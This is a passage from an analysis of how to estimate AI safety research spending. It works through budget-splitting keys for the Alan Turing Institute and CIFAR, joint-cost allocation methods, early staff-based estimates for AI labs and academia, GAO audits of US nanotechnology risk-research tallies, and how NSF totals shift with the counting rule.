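One way to divide an institute's budget is by staff time, since people are usually the largest cost of research. At The Alan Turing Institute, they account for 54 percent of spending. The institute splits its own support costs by the estimated time that staff spend on each program.

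Outsiders rarely get the same information. The accounts report an average of 433 employees, of whom 144 worked in science and innovation and 175 supported them. The other 114 worked in operations, partnerships and leadership. The accounts don't break these figures down by topic, so an outsider would have to go through staff profiles and guess who works on safety.

Even with a correct count of safety researchers, the estimated cost of their work depends on which staff the budget is divided among. Suppose ten of the 144 scientists worked full-time on safety. The institute spent £43.5M, excluding grants to other organizations. Dividing that among all 433 employees gives about £100,000 each, or £1.0M for the ten. Dividing it among only the 144 scientists gives £302,000 each, or £3.0M for the ten.

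The higher figure is better for tallying the cost of safety research, because the scientists need the support staff and the lower figure leaves out most of those staff. But some of the 175 may also do research. If all of them did, the cost per researcher would fall to £136,000 and the total for the ten would fall to £1.4M.

Staff time also leaves out the £14.6M of grants that the institute awarded to universities and other bodies, a quarter of its spending. The accounts list these grants by recipient, not subject. They also record a grant's full expected cost in the year of the award, so some of that money pays for later work. Staff time leaves out computing too, as person-months do.

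### Research groups and publications

Counting research groups is much easier, since most institutes list them on their websites. The count measures how an institute has organized itself. Dividing the budget equally among the groups assumes that they are all the same size, an assumption that can be partly checked using the accounts of The Alan Turing Institute.

The institute describes five research areas: defense and national security, environment and sustainability, health, fundamental research, and digital society and policy. An equal split would give each £11.6M, but the subsidiary that runs the defense program spent £14.1M, and another £1.4M was spent from a related fund provided by a Singaporean defense laboratory. The only named fund clearly for health, from the drug company Roche, spent £1.3M. Health work also drew on other money, so its total is higher, but there's no reason to think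 it was close to defense's.

None of the five areas is called safety, so this key gives a safety share of zero and misses any safety work within them. The defense program, for example, is developing benchmarks for evaluating AI systems that protect power grids and water stations. Whether this counts as AI safety depends on the definition, but counting group names leaves it out either way.

Publications can reveal an institute's safety work because each paper has its own subject. But they measure output rather than spending, and the cost of a paper varies enormously. Suppose an institute publishes 300 papers, 30 of them about safety. Safety makes up 10 percent of the papers, but if a safety paper costs half as much as the others, it makes up only 5.3 percent of the spending.

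A publication count would probably work badly for the Turing. Its defense program takes at least a quarter of the spending, and presumably some of that research is too sensitive to publish. Its heart researchers built an automated system for creating digital hearts and applied it to data from over 55,000 people, and that project might lead to one paper or ten. Many papers also have authors at several institutions. The institute supported University of Cambridge researchers who described an AI weather forecasting system in *Nature*, so a count of either institution's papers could include that one.

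### Internal program budgets

An internal budget shows how much money an institute has set aside or spent under a particular label. It is the only one of the four keys already in pounds or dollars, and auditors have usually checked the accounts it comes from. But it covers only the money that someone chose to label.

The Alan Turing Institute has a Safe and Ethical AI Fund, created from two £1M donations in 2019, one each from the AI company DeepMind and the Aphorism Foundation. In 2024–25 the fund spent £121,008, or 0.2 percent of the institute's total spending. The fund received no new money that year and had £637,000 left at the end. Counting donations would therefore record £2M in 2019 and nothing in 2024–25, while counting spending would spread the same money over many years.

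The figure of £121,008 could be too high for a narrow definition of safety, because the fund's label also covers ethics. It could also be far too low, since it leaves out any safety work paid for from the core grant.

One way to fill that gap is to assume that safety received the same share of the general fund as of the named funds. The institute and its subsidiary spent £42.0M from named funds, of which 0.29 percent went to safety, and £16.1M from the general fund. Applying that percentage to the general fund adds £46,000, for a safety total of £167,000.

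That assumption is weak because named funds largely reflect what outside partners wanted to pay for, such as research on air traffic control or on the security and privacy of national identity systems. An institute may well use its core grant for subjects that no partner will pay for, and safety could be one of them. But much of the general fund pays for administration, and the accounts don't show which effect is bigger.

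The table applies each of these keys to the institute's £58.1M, except publications, for which a count by topic isn't available.

| Key | Safety share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Research areas named for safety | 0% | £0 |
| Named safety fund | 0.2% | £0.12M |
| Named fund, extended to general spending | 0.3% | £0.17M |
| Ten safety scientists (an invented number) | 5.2% | £3.0M |
| Any-focus rule | 100% | £58.1M |

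Someone compiling a tally from the accounts alone should probably enter £0.12M and describe it as the amount spent under a safety label. That figure is recorded spending, though it isn't a good estimate of all the institute's safety work. Entering £58.1M would add 480 times as much, nearly all of it for other research or for running the institute.

A share estimated for one year may not hold for long. The Charity Commission for England and Wales's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows that the institute's spending rose 83 percent between 2021 and 2025, while government contracts grew from 8 to 26 percent of its income. More change is likely, because *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from EPSRC's parent body, UKRI, recommends a single mission centered on national resilience, security and defense. After such a change, the 2024–25 split would be a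 poor guide to the institute's budget.

### When the safety program has its own money

An institute's budget is much easier to divide when a funder pays for safety separately. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds research from quantum materials to child development, runs the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records a C$27M agreement dedicated to this program, running from November 2024 to March 2029.

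CIFAR's *Financial Statements of The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2025) lists the program on its own line. The program spent C$1.645M in the year to March 2025, or 2.8 percent of the whole organization's C$59.3M. The notes divide the C$1.645M into C$1.111M for priority-driven research, C$355,000 for research and capacity building, C$35,000 for engagement and networking, and C$144,000 for other costs. Someone who wants to count only research can leave out the last two categories.

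Including shared costs would have little effect on this total. CIFAR divides rent and overhead among departments by head count, and the cost of its president's office by the time that office's staff spend overseeing each department. It assigned neither to the safety program. These two items add 9.4 percent to other costs in CIFAR's main research division and 0.8 percent in its national AI strategy. Applying these rates to the safety program would add between C$14,000 and C$155,000, bringing its total to at most C$1.80M.

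Figures for the same institute can cover different periods. By March 2025, CIFAR had received or was owed C$3.0M under the agreement, and it carried forward the C$1.4M it had not spent. These accounts cover spending in roughly the first five months of the agreement. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) gives C$2.4M in awards for 12 research projects in calendar year 2025. The two periods overlap from January to March, so adding the figures could count some money twice.

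The program also has a broad definition of safety. According to Davidson, its research covers algorithmic bias, discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks, as well as loss of human control over AI systems. A separate budget line shows how much money went to the program, but anyone using a narrower definition would still have to look at the 12 projects.

The line may also leave out some of the charity's safety work. CIFAR spent C$20.7M that year on research chairs under the national AI strategy. If 5 percent of that paid for safety research, the total would rise by C$1.0M to about C$2.7M. A small share of a large general program can therefore add almost as much safety funding as a small dedicated program.

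### Dividing costs that both aims need

Keys work reasonably well for salaries, because most people's time can be traced to one topic or another. They are harder to justify for a building or computing cluster that every team uses. For example, The Alan Turing Institute occupies 2,305 of the British Library building's 128,125 square meters. It couldn't separate its own energy use, so it reported the whole building's 20.3 million kilowatt-hours. Its share by floor area would be 1.8 percent, or about 366,000 kilowatt-hours.

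Economists have studied joint costs like these. Suppose an institute costs $20M a year. Its safety work alone would cost $9M, and its other work alone $16M. Doing them separately would cost $25M, so combining them saves $5M.

In the simplest case that gives these numbers, the institute spends $4M only on safety, $11M only on other research, and $5M on a building and computers that either side would need in full if it were alone. The methods agree on the $4M and the $11M but differ in how they treat the $5M.

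Write *c*(S) for the cost of safety alone, *c*(O) for the cost of other work alone and *c*(SO) for the cost of both together. The added cost of safety is what the institute would save by dropping it:

*c*(SO) − *c*(O) = 20 − 16 = $4M

This charges the shared $5M entirely to the other work, as if that work had been there first and safety had moved in later. If safety had been first, its cost would be the full $9M. The Shapley split, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages the two orders:

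½ × *c*(S) + ½ × [*c*(SO) − *c*(O)] = ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = $6.5M

Another option is to divide the total in proportion to the stand-alone costs:

*c*(SO) × *c*(S) / [*c*(S) + *c*(O)] = 20 × 9/25 = $7.2M

| Method | Safety | Other work | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | $4M | $11M | $15M | How much would the institute save by dropping this work? |
| Shapley split | $6.5M | $13.5M | $20M | What is each aim's cost if both save the same amount by sharing? |
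| Proportional split | $7.2M | $12.8M | $20M | What is each aim's cost if both save the same percentage by sharing? |
| Stand-alone cost | $9M | $16M | $25M | What would this work cost in an institute of its own? |
| Whole counting | $20M | $20M | $40M | How large is the institute that does this work? |

Only the Shapley and proportional splits add up to the institute's budget, so a tally that reports safety as a share of a larger total should use one of them. The added cost is more useful to a funder deciding whether to keep a safety team, and the stand-alone cost is more useful to one who might build a new safety institute instead.

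An institute's accountants might instead divide the shared $5M in proportion to direct spending, which would give safety 4/15 of it, for a total of $5.3M. Any total for safety from $4M to $9M can be defended, in the sense that neither aim is charged more than it would cost alone. Outside that range, one aim would be subsidizing the other.

The two splits that add up can change when somebody merely relabels the work. Suppose the "other work" is split into health and climate research, each of which would cost $10M alone. Together they would still cost $16M, and safety combined with either one would cost $15M. The institute's total is still $20M, and its safety work hasn't changed. With three aims, the Shapley split averages over six possible orders instead of two. Safety adds $9M in the two orders where it comes first, $5M in the two where it comes second, and $4M in the two where it comes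 last, so its share falls from $6.5M to $6.0M. The proportional split falls further, from $7.2M to 20 × 9/29, or $6.2M. The added cost and the stand-alone cost of safety stay the same.

Someone counting safety funding can treat every institute as having two aims, safety and everything else. This is a convention, but it keeps the estimate of an institute's safety spending from falling just because its annual report has more chapters.

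The inputs are also hard to find. The $16M cost of running the institute without its safety work is an estimate, because the institute doesn't run that way. If the correct figure is $17M, the added cost falls from $4M to $3M, the Shapley split from $6.5M to $6.0M, and the proportional split from $7.2M to $6.9M. The added cost is the most sensitive to this error because it is a small difference between two large numbers, so a 6 percent error in the $16M changes it by a quarter.

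For The Alan Turing Institute, the choice of method would probably matter less than finding out who works on what. Dividing its support costs in proportion to direct spending would add about £22,000 to the £121,008 safety fund, assuming the fund doesn't already include some of them. Misapplying the Shapley method could cause a much larger error. Treating the safety fund and the five research areas as six programs that would each need the full £8.9M of support would assign the safety fund almost £1.5M, more than 12 times what it spent. On its own, the safety fund would need perhaps one part-time administrator, so its stand-alone support cost would be far below £8.9M.

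### Early estimates from staff numbers

The budgets of AI companies and universities are even harder to divide, because they rarely publish a safety budget or a list of who works on safety. The public tally that lists nine funders for 2024 leaves both out of its table, but its author made separate estimates for them. These estimates use the tally's definition of safety, which is research to reduce risks from advanced AI, and exclude work on fairness, privacy and similar issues.

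For companies, the author estimated each safety team's size, multiplied it by a typical salary, and roughly doubled the result to cover benefits, offices and computing.

| Company | Safety team | Cost per person | Estimated annual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6M–$15M |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9M–$20M |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2M–$32M |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2M–$5.5M |

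The ranges in the table are wider than the first two columns imply, presumably because the cost per person also varies in the model. The combined estimate is $32M a year, with a range of $19M to $54M. The low ends in the table add up to $12M and the high ends to $73M. The combined range is narrower because the four guesses are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high.

That reasoning fails if the four guesses share an error, and they all rely on the doubling. The doubling is based on the tax returns of two nonprofit safety organizations, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. Using 1.6 for every company would lower the estimate to about $26M, and using 3.3 would raise it to about $53M, so varying this one assumption covers most of the published range. The author thought the estimate was probably conservative, since a company like OpenAI is likely to spend much more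 on computing than a nonprofit.

DeepMind allows a rough check. The same source puts DeepMind's annual expenses at about $1 billion and its staff at 1,722, or $581,000 per person. A safety team of 5 to 20 people would then cost $2.9M to $11.6M, which is within the estimated range. The team size is a guess in both calculations, so the check tests only the cost per person.

In terms of the joint-cost example, the $32M is a stand-alone cost. The author asked what the teams would cost if they were nonprofits, which is reasonable when comparing companies with donors. The figure isn't what the companies would save by closing the teams, since they would still need most of their computers and offices. Some of the work also helps sell products. For example, the author lists OpenAI's method for training models on human feedback as a contribution to safety, but it also makes chatbots more useful to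 paying customers.

The academic estimate is much less certain. Its lower bound is $220,000 a year and its upper bound is $64M, about 290 times as much. The best guess is $1M, which the author again called conservative. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the lower bound pays for about one person, the best guess for five and the upper bound for 320.

The range is wide mainly because the two ends count different people, so better salary data wouldn't narrow it much. The lower bound includes only academics connected to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the field, while the upper bound adds academics outside it. Universities do a great deal of research on robustness, transparency and safe learning methods that wasn't meant to reduce risks from advanced AI but may help anyway. Another forum writer argued that even after heavily discounting this research, academia contributes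 about as much as the movement itself. Anyone who accepts that argument will estimate near the top of the range, rather than near the bottom as they would if they counted only researchers with the explicit aim of reducing those risks.

Double counting is also a risk. The author believed that philanthropic funders already supported most of the well-known academic safety groups, and a tally of those funders' grants would include that money. Only work that governments or universities paid for should be added, which is one reason the best guess is so low.

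The estimate may be too low even for a strict definition. More than 200 researchers listed AI safety as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles, although many worked at companies or nonprofits. If 50 were academics who spent half their time on safety with government or university money, their safety work would cost $5M at $200,000 per full-time researcher. This example is invented, but its assumptions aren't very unusual.

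A tally should not use the midpoint of the academic range, $32M, because it is 32 times the author's own best guess. It matches the company estimate only by coincidence. The tally could instead report $1M for explicit safety research and list related academic work on a separate line, with its own definition and discount.

Both estimates are early and shouldn't be used as current figures. The company model used LinkedIn staff counts from when Anthropic had 164 employees, and its team sizes were guesses. Multiplying the old totals by company growth would assume that safety teams grew at the same rate as the rest of the company, which a new count would need to check.

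## What did auditors find when agencies reported nanotechnology safety research?

The estimates for AI companies and universities are based on guesses that outsiders can't check against project records. Nanotechnology is a better-documented precedent. US agencies reported each year how much of their nanotechnology spending went to research on the technology's risks, and GAO, Congress's audit agency, twice reviewed the projects counted in the total.

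Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometers, where familiar materials can behave in new ways. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. The new behavior makes the materials useful but could also make them toxic.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal agencies' nanotechnology work but has no research money of its own. Under its reporting scheme, agencies sorted their spending into categories called program component areas. One covered environmental, health and safety research, or "risk research" for short. A project belonged there if its primary purpose was to understand and address the technology's risks. The White House budget office collected a total for each category but did not review individual projects.

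### The 2006 tally

For fiscal year 2006, agencies reported $37.7 million of research on nanotechnology's risks, or 3 percent of the $1.3 billion they spent on nanotechnology. GAO examined 119 projects at the five agencies responsible for 96 percent of the risk research. It found that 22 of the projects, worth $6.5 million, were not mainly about risk. NSF had funded 20 of the 22.

Many of these projects used nanotechnology to solve an environmental or safety problem, such as filtering water, cleaning up soil or detecting toxic gases, rather than studying whether nanomaterials were harmful. Counting an AI program that spots gas leaks as AI safety research would be a similar mistake.

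The mistake came partly from a change in the categories. Until 2004, agencies had a category for nanotechnology that improves the environment. The categories introduced in fiscal year 2005 included no equivalent, although many of the projects were already under way. Program managers told GAO that they put these projects under risk research because no other category was closer. There were probably many such projects to reclassify. *Environmental risks of nanotechnology* (Dunphy Guzman, 2006) found that federal environmental funding for nanotechnology from 2000 to 2004 leaned toward beneficial applications.

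Agencies also had no guidance on whether or how to split a project among categories. Officials stressed only that agencies should not report the same dollar twice. Of the five agencies, only NSF split projects. It funded 16 large nanotechnology centers, many of which did some risk research, and it reported part of their budgets as risk research.

GAO discussed these partial budgets alongside the 22 misplaced projects but didn't say how many of the 22 were centers. If some were, GAO's correction may have removed genuine risk research, because a center can fail the primary-purpose test as a whole even if NSF estimated its risk share accurately.

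The tally also left out relevant work. NIH was developing ways to deliver drugs with nanomaterials, which meant learning how toxic the materials are and whether they build up in the body. NIST was measuring the size, shape and composition of nanomaterials, which people need to know to handle them safely. Both agencies reported this work under other categories because risk was not its main purpose. The tally omitted the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 15 projects on risks, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin, because the FDA had no research budget of its own and generally didn't track its nanotechnology spending.

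GAO did not estimate how much money these omissions represented. Subtracting the $6.5M from $37.7M gives about $31M, which corrects the overcount but not the omissions. This total still counts projects by their primary purpose rather than by the fraction of each project devoted to safety.

### The 2010 tally

By fiscal year 2010, reported risk research had grown to $90.2M, about 5 percent of nanotechnology spending. GAO audited that year's projects in 2012 and added two agencies, FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The table combines the results of both audits and also includes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The number of projects is in parentheses.

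| Agency | Reported, 2006 | Not mainly risk, 2006 | Reported, 2010 | Doubtful, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $21.1M (66) | $6.4M (20) | $27.1M (49) | $10.0M (20) |
| NIH | $5.6M (18) | $0 | $27.7M (58) | $1.3M (3) |
| NIOSH | $4.3M (23) | $0.1M (2) | $9.8M (49) | $0.1M (2) |
| EPA | $3.6M (10) | $0 | $17.6M (32) | $0.8M (3) |
| NIST | $2.4M (2) | $0 | $3.4M (11) | $1.8M (6) |
| FDA | not audited | not audited | $5.3M (29) | $1.5M (9) |
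| CPSC | not audited | not audited | $0.5M (8) | $0 |
| Total | $37.0M (119) | $6.5M (22) | $91.4M (236) | $15.5M (43) |

The totals differ slightly from the published $37.7M and $90.2M because GAO left out some smaller funders and because agencies gave it updated figures or a different type of budget data.

In 2008 GAO concluded that the 22 projects were not mainly about risk. In 2012 it was more cautious, calling the process "inherently subjective" and describing the 43 projects as not clearly risk research. The two columns of rejected projects therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

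Some of the doubtful projects again used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Others studied drugs made with nanomaterials, and GAO couldn't tell how much of that research was about the drugs' safety and how much was about their effectiveness. The health department commented that the law requires regulators to evaluate a drug's safety and effectiveness in relation to each other. In the terms used for AI grants, the cost of a trial that tests both is a joint cost.

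### Several rules in one total

The 2010 total combined figures that agencies had calculated in different ways. NSF officials told GAO that they reported projects with some relevance to risk, even if risk wasn't their main focus. For 18 projects, though, NSF reported only part of the money, so its figure mixes something close to the any-focus rule with fractional counting. NIST also reported only part of the money for two projects. These partial amounts depended on the judgment of program staff, and GAO didn't verify them.

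Under its policy, NIH could not split a single project between categories. Subprojects of a large grant could go in different categories, but the full value of each subproject had to go in one. NIOSH separated out its nanotechnology research and reported all of it as risk research, including work on using nanotechnology to make workplaces safer, on the grounds that this matched its mission. FDA similarly reported all its regulatory research on nanotechnology as risk research, although its mission covers whether products work as well as whether they are safe.

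Three organizations could each believe they were following the same definition and still report different amounts for the earlier $5M vision award. If the study of failures took up 30 percent of the work, an agency that split projects as NSF sometimes did would report $1.5M. An agency with NIH's policy would report nothing, or $1.5M if the study of failures was a separate subproject. A safety institute that followed NIOSH's practice would report the whole $5M.

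GAO blamed the lack of detailed guidance. The written instructions defined the category but didn't explain how to decide whether a project was "primarily" about risk, or how to classify environmental applications and research on measurement.

### The total was too high, but the growth rate was about right

Subtracting the doubtful projects from the published figures lowers both totals by about 17 percent, from $37.7M to $31.2M in 2006 and from $90.2M to $74.7M in 2010. Growth is about 2.4-fold before and after the correction. If *e* is the fraction of each year's total that doesn't belong, then

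corrected growth = reported growth × (1 − *e*₂₀₁₀) / (1 − *e*₂₀₀₆)

If the same fraction of both totals is doubtful, correcting for it doesn't change the growth. If 30 percent of the 2010 total had been doubtful instead of 17 percent, corrected growth would have been about 2.0-fold.

The totals were too high, and the trend may be unreliable too, because the agency figures don't support the assumption that agencies made the same mistakes at a steady rate. The next table uses the project totals that agencies gave GAO, so overall growth is closer to 2.5-fold.

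| Funder | Reported growth | Growth without rejected projects |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | 1.28-fold | 1.16-fold |
| All other audited agencies | 4.0-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Total | 2.47-fold | 2.49-fold |

Reported growth was too high for NSF and for the other agencies combined, but almost exactly right for the total. The rejected share of NSF's money rose from 30 to 37 percent, and that of the other agencies' money rose from under 1 percent to nearly 9 percent. GAO's change in wording may explain part of both increases. NSF had most of the rejected projects, but its share of the tally fell from 57 to 30 percent, which offset the rise in both rejected shares.

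So reported and corrected growth agreed partly by luck. Someone who used the same data to compare NSF with the other agencies, or to measure growth at NSF or the others separately, would not have had the same luck.

### Other reasons to doubt the trend

GAO found several further problems that make it hard to compare the years.

The published totals included nothing for FDA or CPSC before 2009. Reported spending rose by $6.6M that year, from $67.9M to $74.5M, but those two agencies accounted for $6.7M, so reported spending at all the others was flat. Without FDA and CPSC, growth from 2006 to 2010 falls from 2.4-fold to 2.2-fold, and after adjusting for inflation it is 1.9-fold.

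Agencies also reported a mix of budget authority, which is permission to commit funds, and obligations, which are the amounts actually committed. FDA reported obligations for 2009 and budget authority for 2010. Its published 2010 figure was $7.3M, but it told GAO that its obligations for that year were $5.3M.

In February 2012, the initiative's website still listed NIOSH's early estimate of $8.5M for 2010, although NIOSH's later figure was $9.8M. The published 2010 total also left out $8M from the 2009 economic stimulus law that NIH spent on risk research. Including that $8M would raise the inflation-adjusted growth from 1.9-fold to about 2.1-fold.

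Between the two audits, NIST also began splitting projects, which only NSF had done in 2006. A change like this can raise or lower an agency's reported total even if its research stays the same.

Even after these adjustments, reported risk research about doubled in four years. The year-to-year changes are much less reliable, particularly because GAO never audited the projects for 2007 to 2009.

### The Wilson Center's independent count

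The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, ran a separate count through its Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. Rejeski (2006) described the resulting public inventory of more than 200 research projects from eight countries or regions, and put US spending on "highly relevant" risk research at $11M in 2005. According to a report from Pew, the charity that set up the project with the Wilson Center, a broader count would raise this to about $30M.

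For 2006, the Wilson Center read projects' published abstracts and rated each project as highly, substantially, somewhat or marginally relevant to nanotechnology's risks, rather than counting it as risk research or not. It then looked up the projects' budgets in public sources. A highly relevant project's budget still counted in full, so the grades didn't separate out the share spent on safety. But the center published totals at more than one grade, so readers could choose how strict to be.

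Maynard (2008) presented the results to a House committee in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*. The government had just published a list of 246 projects relevant to risk, which it valued at $68M for 2006. Only 62 were highly relevant, with a combined budget of $12.8M. The Wilson Center's own inventory included projects missing from the government's list, so its totals were higher.

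| Count for 2006 | Total |
|---|---|
| Government's list, highly relevant projects only | $12.8M |
| Wilson Center inventory, highly relevant projects only | $20.4M |
| Government's list, highly or substantially relevant | $28.9M |
| Annual tally after GAO's correction | $31.2M |
| Annual tally as published | $37.7M |
| Wilson Center inventory, highly or substantially relevant | $37.8M |
| Government's list, all 246 projects | $68M |

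The largest figure is more than five times the smallest. The counts in the earlier invented examples differed only in the counting rule. These also cover different lists of projects, and "highly relevant" is a narrower test than "mainly about risk." The near match between $37.7M and $37.8M is a coincidence and doesn't mean the published tally was right, since GAO rejected $6.5M of it.

Maynard called the $68M "highly misleading," but agreed that the government was right to list all 246 projects. That seems fair, because the list was useful for finding relevant research, while the total counted $1 spent on a marginally relevant project the same as $1 spent on testing whether a nanomaterial is toxic.

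The Wilson Center's own headline also depended on which list of US research it used. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* compares almost $24M of highly relevant European research with $13M in the US, a figure from the US government's list. Using the $20.4M from the Wilson Center's fuller inventory instead cuts Europe's lead from 84 percent to 16 percent. The lower US figure may still be the better match, because the European estimate also came from an official list, which may have had gaps too. But "nearly twice as much" is too strong, because a better search raised the US total by 59 percent.

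The inventory is also unreliable for measuring growth. Its estimate of highly relevant US research rose from $11M for 2005 to $20.4M for 2006, while the government's tally grew only from about $35M to $37.7M. Some of the increase in the inventory's estimate could be real, but the Wilson Center may also have found more projects.

### Did the errors matter?

In 2008 GAO recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy give agencies better guidance on reporting risk research. The office generally accepted the findings but disputed that more detailed guidance would help. In its reply, which GAO printed, the office called the figures "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and argued that agencies already had more guidance for this topic than for perhaps any other area of federal research. It also noted that GAO had found the agencies' coordination effective despite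 the errors.

This defense is reasonable for some uses of the tally. Correcting the 2006 total lowers risk research's share of nanotechnology spending from 2.9 to 2.4 percent, and few people would change their view of the government's priorities because of that difference.

It is less convincing when a law or target depends on the total. In 2008 a draft bill in the House would have reserved at least 10 percent of federal nanotechnology research money for risk research, or roughly $150M a year. To reach that amount, agencies would have needed another $82M if they started from the government's $68M, or another $137M if they counted only the $12.8M of highly relevant projects. Without a rule for mixed projects, agencies could also have closed part of the gap by relabeling existing work.

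No new guidance followed. GAO repeated its recommendation in 2012 and now lists the original as "Closed – Not Implemented." In 2012, it also recommended performance measures and cost estimates for risk research. GAO closed both of those recommendations as not implemented after an official confirmed in 2016 that no such measures or estimates existed beyond those already in budget and planning documents.

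### What carries over to AI safety

An AI safety tally that several agencies contribute to would probably have the same problems with mixed projects. Its instructions need to explain how to split these projects and include worked examples of common borderline cases. The tally also needs a category for AI that serves a safety purpose, such as software that detects gas leaks or water pollution. The Federation of American Scientists' "applications" category would hold such projects. The nanotechnology scheme had no such category after 2004.

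An audit should also include projects that the tally leaves out. GAO mainly checked projects that agencies had already reported, so it could find plenty of overcounting but very little undercounting. In 2012 it found one omission at NIH, a $35,044 subproject that a keyword search had missed, but only because the subproject was connected to a grant already in the tally.

An audit requires a list of projects and amounts. GAO had to ask each agency for one because the budget office collected only totals.

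Cutting every AI safety total by 17 percent would be a mistake, because that error rate reflects one set of categories and a few agencies' habits, and because a primary-purpose total can also be too low.

Safety research is also harder to separate from other research in AI than in nanotechnology. A study of whether inhaled carbon nanotubes damage rats' lungs is plainly about risk, and it does little to help anyone build a stronger bicycle frame from nanotubes. In AI, a method that helps a vision model read road signs in fog makes the model both more capable and safer. The closest nanotechnology cases were the drug projects, where GAO's analysts couldn't separate safety from effectiveness even after consulting the agencies. Those projects were a minority of the nanotechnology tally, but similar cases could easily make up a large part of an AI tally.

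## How far does the total move when only the method changes?

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that NSF spends nearly $800M a year on AI research. Multiplying that amount by the Federation's percentages for trustworthy AI gives a dollar total for each way of counting.

| What the tally counts | Share of AI funding | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated programs | 2.5% | $20M |
| Grants, primary-purpose rule | 10–15% | $80–120M |
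| Grants, fixed weights of 100 and 40 percent | 13–16% | $106–130M |
| Grants, any-focus rule | 18% | $144M |

The largest total is about seven times the smallest, mostly because of the unit of count. Counting grants instead of programs multiplies the total by four to six, while switching from the primary-purpose rule to the any-focus rule raises it by 20 to 80 percent. Fractional counting has no row because the Federation's labels don't show how much of each grant went to safety.

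The $800M figure is well supported. For fiscal year 2023, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists $773.0M for NSF's AI research plus $24.5M in supplemental funds. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* gives over $800M for the same year.

The percentages are less certain because they come from one directorate. In fiscal year 2021, the computing directorate had $344M of NSF's $701.78M for AI, or 49 percent, according to the 2023 edition of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the agency's budget request. The Federation didn't sample the other half. If that half contains no trustworthy AI research, the primary-purpose total falls to between $39M and $59M and the any-focus total to about $71M. The dedicated programs would still come to $20M, so the largest total would be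 3.5 times the smallest instead of seven times. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since the social science directorate, for example, could well fund research on fairness.

### A portfolio with known shares

An invented portfolio makes it possible to compare every method with the right answer. Suppose a funder makes these awards in one year:

- ten one-year grants of $0.5M, each 90 percent safety
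- twenty one-year grants of $1M, each 25 percent safety
- one $20M award for a five-year institute, 20 percent safety

The institute is the size of TRAILS, but the 20 percent is not an estimate for TRAILS.

The table shows the funder's safety total under each method, first counting the whole institute award in the year the funder makes it, then counting only one year's $4M.

| Method | Institute booked at $20M | Institute booked at $4M |
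|---|---|---|
| Primary-purpose rule | $5M | $5M |
| Fractional counting | $13.5M | $10.3M |
| Fixed weights of 100 and 40 percent | $21M | $14.6M |
| Primary-purpose rule, institute labeled a safety center | $25M | $9M |
| Any-focus rule | $45M | $29M |

The fourth row shows the total if a tally-maker sees "safety" in the institute's name and counts the whole award. With the institute booked at $20M, the total is almost double the correct $13.5M. With the institute booked at $4M, the same mistake gives $9M, close to the correct $10.3M. The closeness is accidental, because the $9M includes $3.7M of other research and leaves out the $5M of safety work in the twenty mixed grants.

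The next table changes one choice at a time to show which matters most.

| Choice | Lower total | Higher total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-purpose or any-focus rule | $5M | $45M | $40M |
| Whether to label the institute a safety center, under the primary-purpose rule | $5M | $25M | $20M |
| Booking the institute by year or in full, under the any-focus rule | $29M | $45M | $16M |
| A weight of 30 or 50 percent for secondary aims | $17M | $25M | $8M |
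| Estimated shares or fixed weights of 100 and 40 percent | $13.5M | $21M | $7.5M |
| Estimating the institute's share at 10 or 30 percent | $11.5M | $15.5M | $4M |

The three largest differences all involve counting awards whole. Under fractional counting, the institute's label doesn't affect the total, and the booking method changes it by only $3.2M. Misestimating the institute's share by 50% in either direction changes the total less than any of the other choices in the table.

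### When do the methods change places?

In the first column of results, the primary-purpose total is the lowest, followed by fractional counting, fixed weights and the any-focus rule. Call the average safety share of the $40M in mixed awards *m*. The fractional total is then

*F* = $4.5M + *m* × $40M

This total stays between the primary-purpose total of $5M and the fixed-weight total of $21M as long as *m* is between 1.25 and about 41 percent. So the order holds for a wide range of shares, provided that safety stays a secondary aim in the mixed awards.

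The primary-purpose total jumps when safety becomes the main aim of the mixed grants. Suppose safety counts as the main aim whenever it gets more than half the money. If safety's share of the twenty mixed grants rises from 49 to 51 percent, the fractional total increases by $0.4M and the primary-purpose total by $20M. At 55 percent, the primary-purpose total is $25M and the fractional total is $19.5M, whereas at 49 percent the fractional total was larger.

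If the institute's share is also 55 percent, the primary-purpose rule, fixed weights and the any-focus rule all give $45M, while the correct figure is $26.5M. The three methods agree only because each now counts every award in full, so their agreement could give someone who tried all three false confidence in the total.

The ranking of the choices changes too. With both kinds of mixed award at 55 percent, neither switching between the primary-purpose and any-focus rules nor labeling the institute a safety center changes the total. Switching from estimated shares to fixed weights moves the total by $18.5M, more than the $16M from booking the institute by year.

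### What should the total be divided by?

Safety's percentage of AI research also depends on whether the denominator is core AI alone or includes the AI work inside other programs. For fiscal year 2025, agencies requested $1.95 billion for core AI and $1.36 billion for AI in other programs, according to the National Science and Technology Council, which later published higher estimates for the same year. The table shows the percentages these figures would give for a hypothetical $100 million in government safety spending.

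| Denominator, fiscal year 2025 | Amount | $100M as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI, requested | $1,954.5M | 5.1% |
| Core AI, later estimate | $2,357.4M | 4.2% |
| All AI, requested | $3,316.1M | 3.0% |
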